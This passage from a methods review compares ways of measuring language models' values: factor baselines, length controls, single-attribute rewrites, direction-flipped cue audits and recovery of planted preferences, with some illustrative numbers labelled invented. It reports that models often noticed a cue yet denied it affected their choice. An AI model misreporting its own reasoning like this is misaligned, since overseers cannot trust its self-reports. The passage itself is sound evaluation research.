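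Scoring higher than unrelated cases is a weak test. A model that always listed honesty, harm and fairness would pass easily, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that generic answers would look perfectly stable. Cases with the same setting and moral foundations but different facts would provide a better baseline. Comparing two sets of lists for the same clean case would also show how close 0.86 is to the highest score we could expect.

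A researcher should also add details that do matter. In the dilemma about the elderly father's driving, the list should change when the researcher adds a diagnosis of dementia, but not when they add the colour of the car. A model that passes both checks recognises the relevant feature, but its list is still a self-report, and the model could name the diagnosis every time without changing its advice.

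### Structure that beats chance

*Plausible but Not Valid* also shows why an apparently close factor match needs a baseline. The models answered four questionnaires using the profiles of 100 real employees, and the researchers compared the resulting factors with the human ones using Tucker's congruence coefficient. They shuffled the item labels 500 times and recalculated the coefficient each time. If k of the 500 shuffles match the human factors at least as well as the unshuffled labels do, the probability of such a match by chance is about (k + 1)/501.

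| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Average after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30, with no usable result for 7 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest average congruence, but ten models' results on it were within the range that shuffling produces, including one with a congruence of 0.856. The evidence for work performance is much stronger, although its average congruence is lower.

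The researchers attribute the high chance level for work engagement to its 17 items and three factors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors. A likelier cause is that the engagement items all go together, so their loadings are mostly positive. The congruence coefficient does not subtract the average loading, which makes any two sets of positive loadings look alike. For example, if four items load 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in one sample and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in another, the congruence is

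(0.28 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.28) / (0.49 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16) = 0.92

even though the order of the items is exactly reversed. Models' value scores could easily have this problem, since a general tendency to express good things would make most loadings positive.

Features from sparse autoencoders need a random baseline too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to a model. In a separate experiment with artificial data, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

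The near-random baselines are not fully random. One allowed each direction to move until its cosine with its starting point fell to 0.8, which can still give it a cosine of 0.6 with something meaningful, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that even when the language model itself had random parameters, and so had learned nothing, its features could get interpretability scores close to those of a trained model. A feature that is easy to name is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

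### Length and style

Labeller models can mistake length for another trait. When three language models rated the verbosity of Contreras's 25 models, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with average word count. People's ratings correlated at only 0.44, so people seem to have judged more than length.

The usual check is a *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely two things are related once a third is held constant. Suppose that nuance has a correlation of 0.30 with being chosen and 0.60 with length, and that length has a correlation of 0.50 with being chosen. The partial correlation between nuance and being chosen is

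(0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √[(1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)] = 0

Nuance doesn't help predict the model's preferences here once we control for length. The model may simply prefer long replies. Or it may prefer nuance, which usually takes more words, in which case controlling for length removes the effect we wanted to measure. Statistics alone can't separate these explanations. The researcher needs short nuanced replies and long simplistic ones, which are rare in ordinary conversations but easy to write.

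### Predicting held-out choices: an invented comparison

Suppose a researcher has interviewed a model about business plans and elicited ten dimensions. The model then chooses between two replies to each of 1,600 other requests for feedback on business plans and each of 400 requests for advice on family disagreements. The researcher shows it every pair several times, in both orders, and keeps the reply it chooses more often.

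The researcher fits a logistic choice model to 1,200 of the business choices, then uses it to predict the other 400 and all the family choices. The random dimensions are random directions in an embedding of the replies, and their results are averages over 1,000 sets of these directions. All the numbers are invented.

| Dimensions | How many | Business plans | Business plans, with length added | Family disagreements |
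|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 1 | 66% | – | 58% |
| Schwartz's values | 10 | 68% | 71% | 66% |
| Elicited dimensions | 10 | 76% | 78% | 67% |
| Random dimensions | 10 | 60% | 68% | 55% |

Schwartz's values reach 68% accuracy on their own, but length alone reaches 66%. Combining the two gives 71%, five points more than length alone. Adding ten random dimensions to length gives 68%, so the values add three points more than random dimensions do.

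The elicited dimensions beat Schwartz's values by eight points on business plans, or 32 choices out of 400. If only the elicited dimensions are right on 72 choices and only Schwartz's values on 40, the standard error of the difference is about √(72 + 40)/400, or 2.6 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck.

On family disagreements, the lead shrinks to one point, well within the margin of error. Testing only on held-out requests for feedback on business plans would not have revealed this. Some of the elicited dimensions were probably about business advice. For example, "Suggests a small trial first" could predict many choices about cafés and none about a quarrel between sisters. The researcher could say that the elicited dimensions describe this model's feedback on business plans better than Schwartz's values do, but not that they describe its values better in general.

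The number of dimensions has to match because even meaningless dimensions contain information about the text. Suppose that replies differ in 100 independent and equally variable ways, and that one particular combination of these differences decides every choice. A set of k random directions captures on average k/100 of the variation in that combination, so the best prediction from them has a correlation of about √(k/100) with it. If the differences follow a bell curve and there are enough choices to estimate the weights well, the share of correct predictions is roughly

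1/2 + arcsin(√(k/100)) / π

Ten random directions would predict 60% of choices and forty would predict 72%. So forty dimensions from an interview could predict choices better than Schwartz's ten values without revealing anything about the model. With few choices to learn from, the bias can instead favor the smaller set, because forty weights are harder to estimate than ten. A researcher with forty elicited dimensions should compare them with forty random ones. To compare them with Schwartz's values, the researcher should select ten of the forty using only the fitting data.

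Wojtowicz and colleagues used a matched baseline of this kind, but for people's choices. Running the full comparison in the table on a current model would take little compute.

### Changing only one thing

Even if a dimension predicts a model's evaluations, the model may be responding to something correlated with it. An experiment can rule this out by changing the dimension and keeping everything else fixed.

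Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the situation around a choice while keeping the two actions the same. They took 302 dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages, and wrote up to three variations of each. These spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family". Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with ten repetitions for each combination of three question forms and two orders.

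Most of the variations made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models generally responded most to the benefits, while the 132 people in a smaller survey responded most to personal relationships. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did, so agreement on fixed cases is weak evidence of which features influence the choice.

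But all three variations favour breaking the rule. A model that leans towards whichever action the added text supports would produce much the same results, whether or not it uses suffering or family as a dimension. Variations that favour keeping the rule would help separate these explanations.

Changing the options themselves is harder because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of reward models, found that a language model asked to change only a response's sentiment may also fix its typos or alter its length. The study therefore rewrites each response twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

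Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for bluntness and 2 points for having no typos, and the original reply is blunt and full of typos.

| Version | Blunt | Free of typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 1 |
| Rewritten to be gentle | No | Yes | 2 |
| Rewritten again to be blunt | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that bluntness raises the score by one point, while comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that it lowers the score by one. If the model chooses between replies, a researcher could offer it the two rewrites as a pair.

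The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. Typos probably meet the first condition, but length may not. If making a reply gentler lengthens it and making it blunter shortens it, the two versions will differ in length even after rewriting twice. The researcher should count the words in both versions and discard pairs that differ too much.

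Researchers with access to a model's activations can also change the dimension there, by steering.

### Pushing the choice both ways

If a model picks the blunter reply half the time, bluntness may not affect its choices, or two opposing tendencies may cancel out. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) looks for such hidden tendencies by asking every question with no added cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with the same cue favouring option B.

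In their main task, a model chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had between one and ten members and differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The seven kinds of cue included a user's stated preference, a survey result and three examples of earlier choices. The researchers tested five models with and without reasoning, presented the groups in both orders, and repeated each comparison eight times. They also adapted two benchmarks: BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday conflicts between values.

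To measure how far a cue moves a model, they use the change in log-odds:

s(A) = ln(odds of choosing A with the cue for A) − ln(odds of choosing A with no cue)

The asymmetry is s(B) − s(A). Suppose a model picks A 50% of the time without a cue, 73% with a cue for A, and still 50% with a cue for B. Then s(A) is 1.0, s(B) is 0 and the asymmetry is −1.0. A researcher who tried only one cue would conclude that the model is easily swayed if the cue was for A, or that it can't be swayed if the cue was for B.

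| | Saving lives | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift from a cue (percentage points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average shift from asking again with no cue (percentage points) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Apparently neutral conditions with a significant asymmetry | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant effects that went against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

An even split between two options often hides a tendency. Some cues backfired, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning shifted in the opposite direction to the one intended in 73% of its significant effects on BBQ. In 78% of significant backfires, the models identified the cue when asked about it afterwards but denied that it had affected their choice.

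The evidence is weaker for values than for demographic groups. Of the three tasks, DailyDilemmas comes closest to testing an evaluative dimension, because its cues favour a value such as honesty. In that task, 8.8% of tests were significant, slightly more than the 5% or so expected by chance, and only 3.4% remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

These results also support testing more than one kind of dilemma. When models already had a preference about whom to save, cues tended to strengthen it more easily than weaken it (r = 0.26). On BBQ and DailyDilemmas, the relation was reversed (r = −0.37 and −0.36). Pooling all three tasks gives r = −0.05, which would suggest no relation.

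A researcher can combine this design with a pair of replies that differ only in bluntness. If the model picks the blunt reply when the user wants bluntness, and the gentle one equally often when the user wants gentleness, it is mostly following the user. If it picks the blunt reply in both cases, bluntness itself seems to affect its choice. If it moves towards the blunt reply more easily than towards the gentle one, it may have a leaning that the even split hid, although it could also just be treating one of the cues as less reliable.

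### Recovering planted preferences

In the clearest example of this test, Plunkett and colleagues planted random attribute weights in two models, then estimated the weights from the models' later choices. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The correlations could be below 1 because the training was imperfect or because they estimated five weights from only 50 choices.

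The test was easy for the logistic model because the researchers gave it the five correct attributes. A harder test would train a model to prefer something unexpected, such as replies that mention a specific date, and then have someone who doesn't know about the preference run a repertory grid or a search for principles. The method passes if the dimension appears on its list after the training but not before. Shenoy and colleagues' work on planted habits came close to this test, but it relied on self-reports.

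A method that can find a preference a model learned from a few thousand similar examples may still miss the model's ordinary values, which emerged gradually from all of its training and may be harder to find.

### The methods compared

In the table, "not run" means that none of the studies in that row appears to have run the test.

| Method and studies | What the researcher supplies | Sense of value reached | Test results | Cost |
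|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human questionnaires: *Do LLMs Have Values?*, *Knowing But Not Doing* | Dimensions, questions, scoring | Stated | Weak link with choices; single change and planted preferences not run | Up to 31.8 million queries |
| Repertory grid | Elements | Stated | Not run | About 1,320 short conversations for 12 elements |
| Similarity maps: Suresh and colleagues, Studdiford and colleagues | Items, wording of the question, names | None directly; shows which differences a model detects | Predicted held-out similarity judgments about objects; failed to recur across GPT-3's tasks; value choices not run | 35,000 judgments per model in the larger study |
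| Values from conversations: Huang and colleagues, Anthropic | Labeller model, grouping, names | Expressed | People accepted most labels; other companies' labellers, length, held-out choices, single change and planted preferences not run | Over 300,000 private conversations per study |
| Factor analysis: Contreras, Ye and colleagues | Questions or prompts, number of factors, names | Stated (Contreras) or expressed (Ye and colleagues) | Passed recurrence; Contreras's factors barely tracked behaviour; held-out choices, single change and planted preferences not run | 258,097 answers for Contreras |
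| Attribute weights: Freedman and Toni, Plunkett and colleagues | List of attributes | Choice-changing | Passed held-out choices and planted preferences; removing the top attribute often changed the choice; length not run | 50 to 500 choices per kind of decision |
| Utilities: Mazeika and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman | List of outcomes | Choice-changing, but without separate dimensions | Passed held-out choices; did not carry over to effort on tasks; planted preferences not run | About ten answers per pair of outcomes |
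| Principles and features from choices: Findeis and colleagues, Movva and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues | Pairs of options, a model to propose or name dimensions | Choice-changing, if experiments confirm the link | Predicted people's choices; a model's own choices not run | As few as 65 pairs |
| Directions in activations: Yu and colleagues, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* | List of values or foundations | None directly; shows what a model represents | Interventions changed questionnaire answers; held-out choices not run | Needs access to the network |
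| Self-reported weights: Plunkett and colleagues | List of attributes | Stated | Partly recovered planted preferences; length not run | Ten prompts per kind of decision |
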